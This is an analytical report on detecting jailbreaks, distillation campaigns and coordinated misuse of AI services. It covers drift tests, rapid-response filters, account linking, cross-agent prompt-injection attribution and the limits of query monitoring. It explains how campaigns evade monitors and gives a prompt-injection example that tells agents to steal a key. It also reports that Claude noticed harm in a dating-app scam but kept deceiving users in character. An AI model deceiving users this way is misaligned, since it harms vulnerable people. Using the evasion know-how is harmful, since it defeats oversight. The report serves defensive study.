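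The test also identifies the features of the hidden states that differ most, which gives analysts a place to start. On a set of jailbreaks against Llama 3, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. The jailbreaks fell into two groups, one with elaborate text around the request and one with direct requests. Harmless prompts divided the same way, so an elaborate prompt alone is not a sign of an attack.

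The main difficulty is that ordinary traffic dilutes the attacks. If attacks make up 1% of a batch, the squared distance between the batch and clean traffic, using the maximum mean discrepancy, is one ten-thousandth of what it would be if the whole batch were attacks. Testing one topic or product at a time can raise the share of attacks in a batch. The reference traffic also has to be clean, because a jailbreak that is equally common in both sets produces no difference between them.

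A provider can run a test that takes less computing, using the scores its safety filter already produces. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, compared the latest scores with a fixed reference. The method detected 86.8% of artificial shifts. When it used the latest 100 scores, detection took about 40 prompts on average. But these shifts mostly replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones, a far larger change than the early spread of a jailbreak. On mixed traffic, false alarms were 5.4 times as common until Leong recalibrated the limit.

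A fall in the number of flagged prompts can also mean that the filter has stopped working. Some filters are reasoning models, which use up tokens before they give a score. Leong found that three such models returned no valid score for any of 100 prompts when limited to 16 tokens. The software should record missing scores as errors, because the logs will not show the failure if it replaces them with a default score.

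Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, test whether any known attack method explains a stream of attack prompts. For each known method k, they calculate pₖ, the share of stored examples that are at least as unusual for that method as the new prompt. They average −ln pₖ over the latest ten prompts. This average is about 1 if the prompts come from method k. For a single prompt more unusual than 95% of the stored examples, −ln pₖ is about 3.

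The system takes the lowest average among the known methods and raises an alarm if that average exceeds a limit three times in a row. Using the lowest average means a complete switch from one known method to another should not cause a lasting alarm, because one known method still fits.

The researchers tested this with eleven attack methods, treating each in turn as unknown. The system detected 46% of switches to the unknown method, and a version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 65%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known method. New methods that resembled a known one usually went undetected.

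In a replay of stored attacks, adding either version to an existing filter blocked 7 to 10 percentage points more of the attacks that had originally succeeded. In streams that contained a new method, this meant sending another 8% to 16% of the prompts for stricter review. The test streams contained only attacks, so a provider would first have to separate attacks from its ordinary traffic.

### From a few examples to a whole family

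Once a provider has caught a new jailbreak, it can use a language model to write similar ones and train a filter on them. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) gave a model an example attack and had it write others in the same style on different harmful subjects. They generated 1,000 examples for each of six attack strategies, then trained an input filter on these and on harmless prompts.

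Given one original example of each strategy, the trained filter made attacks of the same kind succeed 99.6% less often, and unseen variants 93.6% less often. A filter built from text-matching rules also did well against attacks of the same kind, but much less well against variants. Writing more examples of each jailbreak improved the trained filter considerably. The method works only after somebody has recognised a successful attack, so it depends on the monitoring described above.

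Other systems learn from the attacks they detect. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) treats unfamiliar inputs as possible jailbreaks and learns from them. It blocked all the test attacks of a new type after a median of two updates. On familiar data, it scored 85% on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. *From static to adaptive* (2025) proposes a memory of past attacks that grows as the system finds new ones. Automatic updates create another risk, because attackers can poison the examples used for rapid response, as *Rapid Poison* (2026) demonstrates.

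Anthropic adopted rapid response when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, aiming to strengthen its filters within days to weeks of discovering a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes three ways of finding jailbreaks. Programs analyse stored traffic more thoroughly than real-time filters can, Anthropic rewards researchers who report jailbreaks, and outside firms watch public forums and black markets.

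Outside reports can matter more than traffic data for noticing a new jailbreak. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way around Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The US government then imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model on 12 June. By 30 June the company had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). However, the filter also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

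Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale to help companies decide which jailbreaks are most urgent. The scale rates jailbreaks by how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks they work on, and how easy they are to use and to obtain. A public jailbreak gets the highest score for being easy to obtain, so near-duplicate prompts from many unrelated accounts would be a reason to treat a jailbreak as more urgent.

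## How are separate accounts and sessions linked to one campaign?

When the same jailbreak appears on a hundred accounts, a hundred people may have copied it from a forum, or one operator may control all the accounts. Investigators tell these cases apart using account metadata, such as payment cards and network addresses, and behaviour, such as which prompts each account sends and when.

### Metadata and behaviour

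| Kind | Match that may link two accounts | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The same card | A company pays for its staff |
| Network | The same address or proxy | Colleagues, students or customers of one VPN |
| Device | The same unusual mix of hardware and settings | Identical office computers |
| Sign-up | Registration minutes apart, with similar email addresses | A class registers together |
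| Wording | The same rare phrase or prompt template | Both users copied it from a website |
| Tool use | The same order of calls and the same response to errors | Both users run the same agent software |
| Timing | Activity that starts and stops together | The same working hours |
| Topic | The same narrow subject | A news event or a school assignment |

A match is stronger evidence if it is rare among unrelated accounts. Investigators can express this as a likelihood ratio:

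likelihood ratio = P(match if one operator controls both accounts) / P(match if different people control them).

Suppose 30% of account pairs with the same operator share a payment card, compared with one in 10 million unrelated pairs. A shared card is then 3 million times as likely when two accounts have the same operator. If the odds that two accounts have the same operator start at one to a million, a shared card raises them to three to one, a probability of 75%. If 50% of pairs with the same operator share a browser version, compared with 5% of unrelated pairs, a shared version is only 10 times as likely and raises the odds to one to 100,000.

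The ratios of independent clues multiply, so seven clues as weak as the browser version would raise the odds to ten to one. But clues are often related. Users in one city tend to have the same language, time zone and network provider, so counting each of these separately exaggerates the evidence.

A single piece of metadata can connect an account to events outside the provider's records. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with two publicly known hacking groups' activity. Phishing messages had reportedly also come from the email address of at least one account.

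Public behaviour can link accounts when the provider has no metadata on some of them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who wrote comments and drew cartoons about American tariffs for fake accounts on X. A second set of X accounts falsely claimed that somebody had stolen their ChatGPT data. This second set did not seem to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so OpenAI had to rely on what the accounts did in public. They often reposted or replied to the tariff accounts, and once, accounts from both sets quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. Every account that quoted it dated from late 2025 and had few or no followers. OpenAI concluded that the two sets were probably one operation.

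One of the tariff accounts had posted images that an earlier Chinese influence operation had shared. OpenAI judged this was not enough to establish a connection. Anyone can copy an image, so the match is only weak evidence that the same people were behind both.

### From links to clusters

Investigators can represent matches between accounts as a graph, with accounts as nodes and matches as lines between them. The simplest way to find campaigns is to group all accounts that are connected, directly or through others. If accounts A and B share a payment card, and B and C share a rare prompt template, then A and C end up in the same group even though they have no direct match.

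One bad link can therefore merge two unrelated groups. Suppose D, E and F share a different card, and C and D use the same VPN, a service that hides a user's own network address. If the VPN counts as a link, all six accounts form one cluster. But if the VPN has 50,000 customers, sharing it is very weak evidence that C and D are connected, and without that link the accounts form two clusters of three.

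False links do much more damage once they become common. If a system compares 100,000 unrelated accounts and wrongly links one pair in 200,000, each account averages half a false link, and the false clusters stay small. If it wrongly links one pair in 50,000, each account averages two false links, and random graph theory predicts that about 80% of the accounts will fall into one cluster.

To prevent this, investigators can ignore values that too many accounts share, or require two independent matches before linking a pair. They can also weight each link and remove those with weights below a threshold. Some algorithms find groups of accounts with many links to each other and few to accounts outside the group, then remove the links between groups.

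The number of comparisons is another problem, since 100,000 accounts form about 5 billion pairs. A provider can sort the accounts by card, address or prompt template and compare only those that share at least one value.

### Attacks on separate agents

Sometimes there are no attacker accounts to compare, because the attacker has hidden instructions in material that a company's agents read (prompt injection). *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a code review that contains an instruction to steal a secret key. Minutes later, the company's customer-support agent receives a reworded version, and its data-analysis agent receives a third. Each agent's filter handles only one suspicious event. The company can compare the three sessions only if its agents' traffic passes through a shared proxy, such as the gateway described earlier.

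The study defines the task by five conditions:

1. The same outside attacker is behind all the sessions in a campaign.
2. The attacker plants each instruction separately, and the company's own systems do not carry it from one session to another.
3. The agents share no messages, memory or execution records.
4. The sessions happen at different times, with ordinary traffic between them.
5. The proxy records prompts, tool calls, their outcomes and their timing, but not what happens inside the model or the agent.

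Together, these conditions prevent investigators from tracing an attack as it passes from agent to agent, so they have to rely on similarities between the sessions. Park and colleagues' system turns each session into three fingerprints, each a list of numbers.

| Fingerprint | What it contains | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Counts of one, two or three successive tool calls, with their success or failure; the next tool after an error; broad types of tactic | 0.6 |
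| Timing | Number of calls, length of session, gaps between calls, size of the data | 0 |
| Wording | Short sequences of characters and bytes in the prompt, with rare sequences counting for more | 0.4 |

The system compares two fingerprints, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

This is 1 if the two lists have the same proportions and 0 if they have no features in common. The total score for two sessions is

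score = 0.6 × cos(tool use) + 0 × cos(timing) + 0.4 × cos(wording).

If two sessions have a similarity of 0.9 in tool use and 0.5 in wording, their score is 0.54 + 0.20 = 0.74, whatever their timing.

Park and colleagues chose the weights by trying combinations in steps of 0.1 and keeping the one whose clusters best matched the known campaigns in a calibration dataset. The system needs no labels after that. They leave open whether timing could help elsewhere, since logs from a live service might contain more informative delays. Giving tool use and wording equal weight worked slightly better than the chosen weights, so the exact weights seem to matter little.

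The researchers clustered the sessions with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups, using 1 minus two sessions' score as the distance between them. HDBSCAN treats links to isolated sessions as longer, connects all the sessions into a tree using the shortest links, and then removes links, starting with the longest. It keeps groups that stay together over a wide range of distance cut-offs. A group needed at least three sessions, and the algorithm could leave the rest unassigned, which suits ordinary traffic and one-off attacks.

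### Results on synthetic sessions

The benchmark has 2,000 sessions, of which 70% are harmless, 15% are isolated attacks and 15% belong to campaigns. The harmless sessions come from two existing test suites for agents. Language models generated the attacks from profiles of invented attackers, each with a goal, a writing style and preferred tools.

The main measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that two sessions from the same campaign score higher than two from different campaigns. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect system gives 1. The combined score had an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.78 for tool use alone, 0.71 for wording and 0.56 for timing.

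Four detectors that score one session at a time did little better than guessing when adapted to link sessions. They treated two sessions as linked if their attack scores were similar, and the best detector reached 0.52. Two unrelated attacks can both look 90% likely to be harmful, so similar scores are weak evidence of a link.

Language models acting as judges also scored between 0.50 and 0.51, but they received the sessions in 40 batches of 50. If the batches were random, only about 2.5% of same-campaign pairs would have been in the same batch, so the result is weak evidence of how well a model could compare two sessions side by side.

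An AUC of 0.82 overstates how useful the scores would be in practice, because it compares only campaign sessions with one another. Across all the traffic, 1,728 of the 1,999,000 pairs of sessions come from the same campaign. Only 2 of the 20 highest-scoring pairs were correct, and 5 of the top 100. The top 20 were still more than 100 times as likely to be correct as random pairs, but an analyst checking them would have had 18 false leads. Harmless sessions also form clusters, because people who do similar work use similar tools.

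Park and colleagues therefore recommend running the system after a first filter and using it to rank sessions for analysts rather than to block anyone. If that filter removed all 1,400 harmless sessions and kept every attack, the share of correct pairs would rise from about one in 1,160 to one in 104.

The data also make the task easier because each invented attacker had a set writing style, so the system may partly have been recognising styles. To test this, the researchers generated new sessions in which each attacker used two styles and several attackers shared each style. They compared pairs of sessions from one attacker in different styles with pairs from different attackers in the same style. The combined AUC fell to 0.60, and wording alone scored 0.27, which is worse than guessing. Tool use alone still reached 0.69, so it is probably the more reliable way to link sessions when several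 attackers use similar text.

The researchers also ran scripted tasks in two real agent frameworks, OpenClaw and LangGraph, with AUCs between 0.66 and 0.71. In OpenClaw, redacting the prompts lowered the AUC from 0.70 to 0.58. On the main benchmark, deleting a random half of the tool calls lowered it only from 0.82 to 0.76. A company that can't keep prompts may therefore still be able to link some sessions, though less reliably, if it keeps the order of the tool calls. No test on live attacks with known operators has confirmed these figures.

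### Distillation campaigns

The largest published cases of linked accounts involve distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the technique transfers skills from large models to smaller ones at low cost. Companies routinely distil their own models, but Anthropic forbids others to distil Claude without permission and does not sell access to it in China.

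A distillation campaign is hard to recognise from one prompt. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a request to act as an expert data analyst and explain the reasoning in full. Many ordinary users write such prompts, but the prompts become suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all targeting the same narrow skill.

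In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy developer could also produce. In September, Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven Chinese companies.

| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
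| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor way to rank the campaigns. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate is more than three times as high. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports an earlier Anthropic figure for Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. This period overlaps with the one in the September report, so the two figures cannot be added.

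The volume per account varied greatly. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. A provider might notice that volume without linking accounts. But Anthropic also found that Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and shown them Claude's answers. These requests came through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six a day each. Any per-account limit low enough to catch this traffic would also catch many ordinary users.

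### From a cluster to a named company

Evidence that accounts act together does not show who controls them. Many of the accounts belonged to proxy services, which resell access to AI models. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Some accounts in one pool that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Network and payment links may therefore lead to a reseller, and investigators need other evidence to separate its customers.

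In the February cases, Anthropic combined several kinds of evidence:

- **DeepSeek:** The accounts had shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. Details attached to the requests led to particular researchers at the company.
- **Moonshot:** The campaign used several types of account, which made the coordination harder to see. Details of the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff.
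- **MiniMax:** Request details and infrastructure pointed to the company, and the timing fitted its public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of the traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors and behaviour on their own platforms. Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions.

Outsiders cannot verify much of this. Anthropic can count the exchanges in its own logs, but it infers the operator's identity from records that it has not published. It also competes with the companies it accuses. In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA similarly accused Chinese AI companies in a joint advisory. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said that the companies had spread their activity over several model providers and cloud platforms, and that the Chinese government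 was probably aware of it.

Alibaba, one of the accused companies, did not immediately respond to Reuters in June. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) reports that Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg on the September accusations and that DeepSeek had not replied to a request sent outside office hours.

The Chinese government has rejected the American accusations in general. US officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3, released in July 2026. China's commerce ministry replied that the US actions "lack any actual evidence", according to CSET's translation of the statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that outside researchers also pointed to a lack of evidence in that case. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations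 on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a further denial from 9 September, the day before Anthropic published its longer list. The ministry called distillation a common and neutral practice that American companies also use.

Part of this dispute is about rules rather than facts. Anthropic's head of threat research told Bloomberg that the company improves its own models through distillation and objected only to unauthorised distillation. But the claim that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their customers' requests to Claude is factual, and the two companies' server records could help settle it.

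### A network of dating apps

In the dating-app case from the start of this report, the separate conversations looked harmless for a different reason. A studio based in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of the people on them, though the apps advertised their matches as entirely human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented personalities, which exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people.

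The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and Anthropic's rules do not forbid such apps in themselves. The deception depended on facts outside the conversation. Users did not know that they were talking to a machine, and they bought coins in the app to pay for more messages. The studio also put real people among the matches, about one for every three AI personalities, to make video calls and reassure users.

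In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, for example when a user disclosed a serious illness, but it stayed in character. A refusal in any one conversation would not have revealed the size of the network.

The studio's development work probably helped investigators, since the studio had to describe how its 20 similar dating apps worked. The accounts Anthropic banned included a large set of disposable ones and others that belonged to the studio's employees. Anthropic also identified a proxy server in the United States that the operation used to route its traffic.

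Other operations are less uniform. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia whose members ran investment, romance and gambling scams and impersonated the police. Grouping these accounts by topic alone would have split them up, but their methods were more alike, since members across the network created false identities and forged documents. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes another Cambodian network, which posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. It used both manual prompts and an automated chatbot, so timing and wording could differ considerably within the operation.

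### Bans and returns

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators usually work out what an operator was doing and, "where the evidence allows", who they were. The company then bans the accounts, improves its filters and shares what it has learned. It can ban a cluster of accounts without identifying the operator, but knowing who the operator is makes it easier to find the rest of their accounts.

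Operators often come back after they are banned. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. The operator of the disguised platform for virologists regained access within days of a ban in May 2026, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an influence operation, probably Russian, had also returned.

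Someone who opens a new account with a different card and email address can no longer be linked to the old account by those details, but may keep the same habits. A provider that keeps the prompt templates and sequences of tool calls from a banned campaign can use them as fingerprints to compare with the behaviour of new accounts. Park and colleagues warn that such fingerprints can reveal personal writing habits. They recommend restricting access to the fingerprints and deleting the ones from harmless sessions first.

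Anthropic now also requires some users to verify their identity if it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans anyone who doesn't comply. Innocent users whose accounts are in a suspicious cluster can therefore keep their access if they are willing and able to show their documents.

### Sharing between companies

A lead from another company can reveal a network that a provider has missed. OpenAI began investigating the Cambodian scam operation after a tip from WhatsApp, where the scammers contacted their targets. OpenAI later passed further indicators to other companies and the authorities. In the dating-app case, Anthropic told the developers whose models had suggested replies and edited pictures, and gave Apple and Google details of the apps.

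Companies most easily share technical indicators, such as web domains, network addresses and app names. Another company can search its logs for these without receiving anyone's conversations. But a campaign's operator can replace most of them, and a search for a proxy service's address may also return accounts belonging to the service's innocent customers.

Broader warnings can help companies that have not yet been affected. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers distillation and the growing use of AI in malware development and social engineering. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, published its brief on distillation on the same day as Anthropic's first disclosure, to inform technical and policy safeguards. Such publications describe a type of campaign, so a company needs more specific data to recognise a particular one.

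Prompts would be more informative, but sharing them could expose people who have done nothing wrong. According to Anthropic, for example, the requests that Moonshot forwarded included internal code and working passwords from several Chinese companies. The engineer who entered this data thought they were using Kimi.

Services could share a fingerprint of each prompt and keep the text private. An ordinary cryptographic hash is of limited use because changing a single letter of the prompt produces a completely different hash. To match variants, the fingerprint has to stay similar when the wording changes slightly, without revealing the original. According to Park and colleagues, BinaryShield, a system by Gill, Isak and Dressman, shares privacy-preserving fingerprints of prompts between separate AI services. It covers prompts that a service has already flagged as injection attacks, so it would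 not help with distillation prompts that no filter flags.

Park and colleagues assume that one organisation controls their system's proxy. To use the system across companies, they suggest methods such as private set intersection, which lets two parties find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. The basic form finds only exact matches, so it works better for card numbers and email addresses than for reworded prompts.

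## When does a campaign look the same as ordinary traffic?

If a campaign's accounts share no payment card, device or network address, a provider can compare only their requests. Similar requests are weak evidence of a common operator, because ordinary users send them too. Hundreds of students ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, a company's scripts send one template from several accounts, and a customer comparing models may send each one the same thousand test questions. A search for unusually similar accounts will therefore find some group even in a week without a campaign.

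Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, calls this obstacle the benign-coordination barrier. Suppose a monitor scores groups of accounts by how unusual they are and raises an alarm if the week's highest score exceeds a limit, B. To keep false alarms to a share α of the weeks without a campaign, the provider has to choose B so that

P(highest innocent score ≤ B) = 1 − α.

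A campaign sets off the alarm only if it scores above B. The most distinctive innocent group determines B, so a campaign may be far more distinctive than a typical group of users and still go unnoticed.

Each additional innocent group raises the limit, just as testing more slices of traffic requires a stricter threshold for each. In one of Khilar's simulations, 100 accounts sent queries to an image classifier. Tests of how closely the queries clustered detected every campaign at first, but detected none once each period included one innocent group whose queries were also tightly clustered.

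### A trial on chatbot conversations

Khilar's main experiments, published in October 2026, use English conversations from WildChat. The dataset replaces each user's network address with a code (a hash), and Khilar treated each code as one account. Khilar developed the monitor on 56 weeks of conversations, using the last 24 as test weeks. Repeated testing on the same weeks can make a method look better than it is, so Khilar then froze the design and ran it once on 17 later weeks not used in development.

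The monitor works in four steps each week:

1. It converts every request into an embedding and combines each account's embeddings into a summary of its topics.
2. It adjusts each summary for what was normal in the previous four weeks.
3. It looks for a group of accounts that deviate from normal in the same direction.
4. It scores that group and compares the score with those from earlier weeks.

Khilar added 50 campaign accounts that together sent about 1,640 requests a week, or about 33 each, so no account stood out by volume. In the simplest campaign, the accounts sent mathematics questions from a public training dataset, as a company might do to distil a model.

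Khilar compared three versions of the monitor. The "two-scale" version gives more weight to accounts that deviate further from normal. The "hollowed" version uses only the direction in which they deviate. The "multi-outlier" version also uses direction, but scores up to 20 groups instead of one. The table shows how often each raised an alarm in the 17 later weeks.

| Traffic added | Two-scale | Hollowed | Multi-outlier |
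|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Campaign with mathematics questions | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| The same campaign, half disguised | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Campaign with randomly chosen requests from real users | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Innocent test of a model from 10 accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Innocent test of a model from 3 accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |

Monitors that examined one account at a time caught at most 1% of the campaigns in the 24 earlier test weeks, so comparing accounts helps. But an innocent company testing a model from ten accounts set off the alarm as often as a distillation campaign did. The monitor detects accounts that concentrate on a subject other users seldom raise, whatever their reason. In the earlier weeks, the two-scale version caught 94% of campaigns that used questions written by people and 79% of those that used machine-generated ones,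 although Khilar had expected it to recognise machine-generated questions.

Disguise made campaigns less useful to the attacker. Khilar trained a small model on the answers that each campaign would have collected. With 3,000 requests, the undisguised campaign raised the model's score on school mathematics by 10.4 percentage points. The best campaign that escaped every monitor raised it by 4.4 points, or 42% as much, because few requests are both useful for training and typical of real users. The test used one small model and 400 problems, so 4.4 points is only about 18 problems. When the model being trained already had the skill, disguise caused the attacker no measurable loss.

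There are also reasons to be cautious about the detection rates. Khilar worked alone, and 74 of the 184 predictions recorded before the experiments failed, according to the published log. WildChat contains consumer chats, while distillation campaigns often use the interfaces that providers sell to developers. Network addresses don't reliably identify individuals, because people can share one or use several. The amount of innocent coordination also changes over time. Khilar compared real weeks with artificial ones made by shuffling requests among accounts. The strongest shared pattern was 1.14 times as strong in the real weeks as in the artificial ones during the first period, and 2.22 times as strong during the second. A provider therefore has to measure innocent coordination in its own traffic.

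Scale is a more serious problem. Campaign accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each test, but 50 accounts would be 0.05% of a service with 100,000. When campaign accounts were 2.5% of the total or less, Khilar found no monitor that caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms near the intended rate. The 86% to 100% in the table therefore doesn't estimate what a large provider would catch.

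Khilar's monitor, like others with a rolling baseline, is poor at detecting gradual change. When the campaign grew slowly in the 17 later weeks, the hollowed version's detection rate fell from 98% to 32%.

### A limit on every test

If an innocent group behaves exactly like the campaign, no statistical test can tell them apart. Let π be the probability that such a group appears in a given week. A week with the campaign then looks the same as a week with the innocent group, so a test with false-alarm rate α satisfies

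P(alarm | campaign) = P(alarm | innocent group) ≤ α/π.

The inequality holds because any alarm about the innocent group is false, and false alarms can occur in at most a fraction α of innocent weeks.

For example, suppose that α is 1% and π is 20%. In 1,000 weeks without a campaign, the innocent group appears in about 200, and the test is allowed about 10 false alarms. Even if all 10 fall in those 200 weeks, the test raises an alarm in only 5% of them, so it catches at most 5% of campaigns in any one week. To catch half of them, the provider would have to accept false alarms in at least 10% of weeks without a campaign.

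Watching for longer can help. If innocent groups appeared independently in a fifth of weeks, a given group would appear three weeks running only 0.8% of the time (0.2³), so a campaign that persisted could stand out. But some innocent groups persist too, such as a class with homework all term. If the campaign's requests differ even slightly from innocent ones, the evidence also builds up each week, so disguise only delays detection.

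Relays may come closest to matching ordinary traffic exactly, because real people write the requests, as they did when Moonshot forwarded its customers' requests to Claude. Khilar did not simulate a relay, so it is unclear how well the monitor would detect one. An account that mixes many people's sessions might change topic more abruptly than a single user's would.

Some campaigns look like ordinary business. Anthropic describes an operator who used Claude to buy goods for Russian government and defence customers. The requests for quotes, tender documents and supplier searches each looked routine. Briefings to the operator's director made the purpose much clearer, describing the work as a way to evade European trade controls.

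### Partial links between accounts

In large populations, the monitor failed mainly because it didn't find the right accounts. When Khilar gave the two-scale score the correct 50 accounts, they exceeded the limit even in a population of 10,000. When the monitor had to select the accounts itself, it selected different ones.

Metadata that links a few of the accounts makes the search much easier. Suppose a shared payment card identifies 15 of the 50 accounts. The provider can then look for other accounts whose requests deviate from normal in the same direction as those 15. If the 15 accounts ask about mathematics, the provider can ignore a class of chemistry students, even if it is the most distinctive group on the service.

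Starting with 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar recovered 96% to 100% of them in populations of 2,500 to 10,000. The conditions were favourable because the starting accounts were all correct, the system was given the size of the campaign, and Khilar set the thresholds with knowledge of the test data. In practice, one innocent account in the starting set could lead investigators to that user's colleagues or classmates.

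The provider can also start with the requests and then use metadata. In the earlier test weeks, the two-scale version flagged only 12% to 31% of a campaign's accounts, but at least 94% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign. Investigators could check those accounts' cards and addresses to find the others.

### Base rates and wrongly flagged users

Even an accurate detector will mostly flag innocent accounts if campaign accounts are rare. Suppose a service has a million accounts, one in 10,000 belongs to a campaign, and a detector classifies 99% of campaign accounts and 99% of innocent accounts correctly. It would flag 99 of the 100 campaign accounts and 9,999 innocent ones, so about 99% of the flagged accounts would be innocent.

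| | Campaign accounts | Innocent accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,098 flagged accounts, 99, or about 1%, belong to a campaign. If the provider banned every flagged account, it would ban about 100 innocent accounts for each one in a campaign. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.01% of innocent accounts.

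If a second detector were equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, both would flag about 98 campaign accounts and 100 innocent ones. But two detectors that examine requests will probably make many of the same mistakes, since both would flag a company's test run as unusual. Payment or identity records are more useful as a second check because they provide different information.

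Khilar estimates that the multi-outlier version would flag about 160 innocent accounts a week in a population of 100,000. If one account in 10,000 belonged to a campaign, that population would contain only ten campaign accounts.

A wrongful ban can cut a student off from their work or stop a company's customer service. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, equal to about 11% of the number of appeals. In the previous half-year, it received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, or about 3%. These figures cover bans for every reason, so they do not measure the accuracy of campaign detection. They also do not show how many bans were wrong, because most banned users did not appeal. Many of those users probably had disposable accounts, but others may have given up.

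A user banned by Anthropic can log in and fill out a form to have the safeguards team investigate. But users can appeal only after losing access, so there is a strong case for human review before a ban. Khilar also recommends such review, and advises providers to expect some alarms to come from legitimate test runs.

At ten minutes per account, reviewing the 10,098 flagged accounts would take one person almost 1,700 hours, or about a year of work, so the provider has to narrow the list first. Reviewers also need more than the requests, because a person cannot tell which of two identical sets of questions came from a campaign either. They could ask the customer about the test run, check the payment records or confirm that the company exists. Anthropic similarly found that a classifier cannot reliably identify a user's purpose in advanced biology. It wants to rely more on evidence about accounts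 and institutions, and to offer the most advanced capabilities only to trusted users.

A provider could also test a suspicion by slowing down the flagged accounts at randomly chosen times and checking whether other accounts took over their work. In Khilar's simulations with up to 2,500 accounts, this exposed every campaign that moved its work to other accounts, but it also raised an alarm for innocent teams with backup accounts in 82% to 98% of runs. The experiment would take twelve weeks, and the provider would slow down about 16 to 42 legitimate accounts for each campaign detected.

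### Missing records

All these methods require a history of requests, which some customers do not allow a provider to keep. Under zero data retention, the provider does not store a customer's prompts and answers after processing them. Filters can still check each request as it arrives, but OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says the company's existing safeguards for these customers evaluate every interaction separately. A model's developer may have even less information when it sells through a cloud company. AWS's *Data retention* describes a setting in which Amazon's cloud service neither stores requests and answers nor shares them with the developer.

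OpenAI makes customers with zero data retention responsible for making sure their own users follow its rules. This fails if the customer helps users evade them. According to Anthropic, the disguised platform for virologists used a zero-retention service to hide its content. After the bans in May 2026, the platform's users could still reach Claude through partners with zero retention.

Anthropic now keeps the prompts and answers of its Fable and Mythos models for at least 30 days because, according to its *Covered Models*, some misuse becomes detectable only across many requests. Older models remain available with zero retention, and eligible customers can temporarily use Fable with zero retention too. Thirty days may also be too short. Khilar's monitor sets its limits from at least eight earlier weeks, so a provider that deleted the text after 30 days would have to keep the calculated scores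 for longer.

OpenAI has tried to avoid such a requirement. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was testing a system called Private Safety Processing with early customers. Programs look for patterns across related interactions, while the text stays on the customer's infrastructure or under encryption keys the customer controls. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert.

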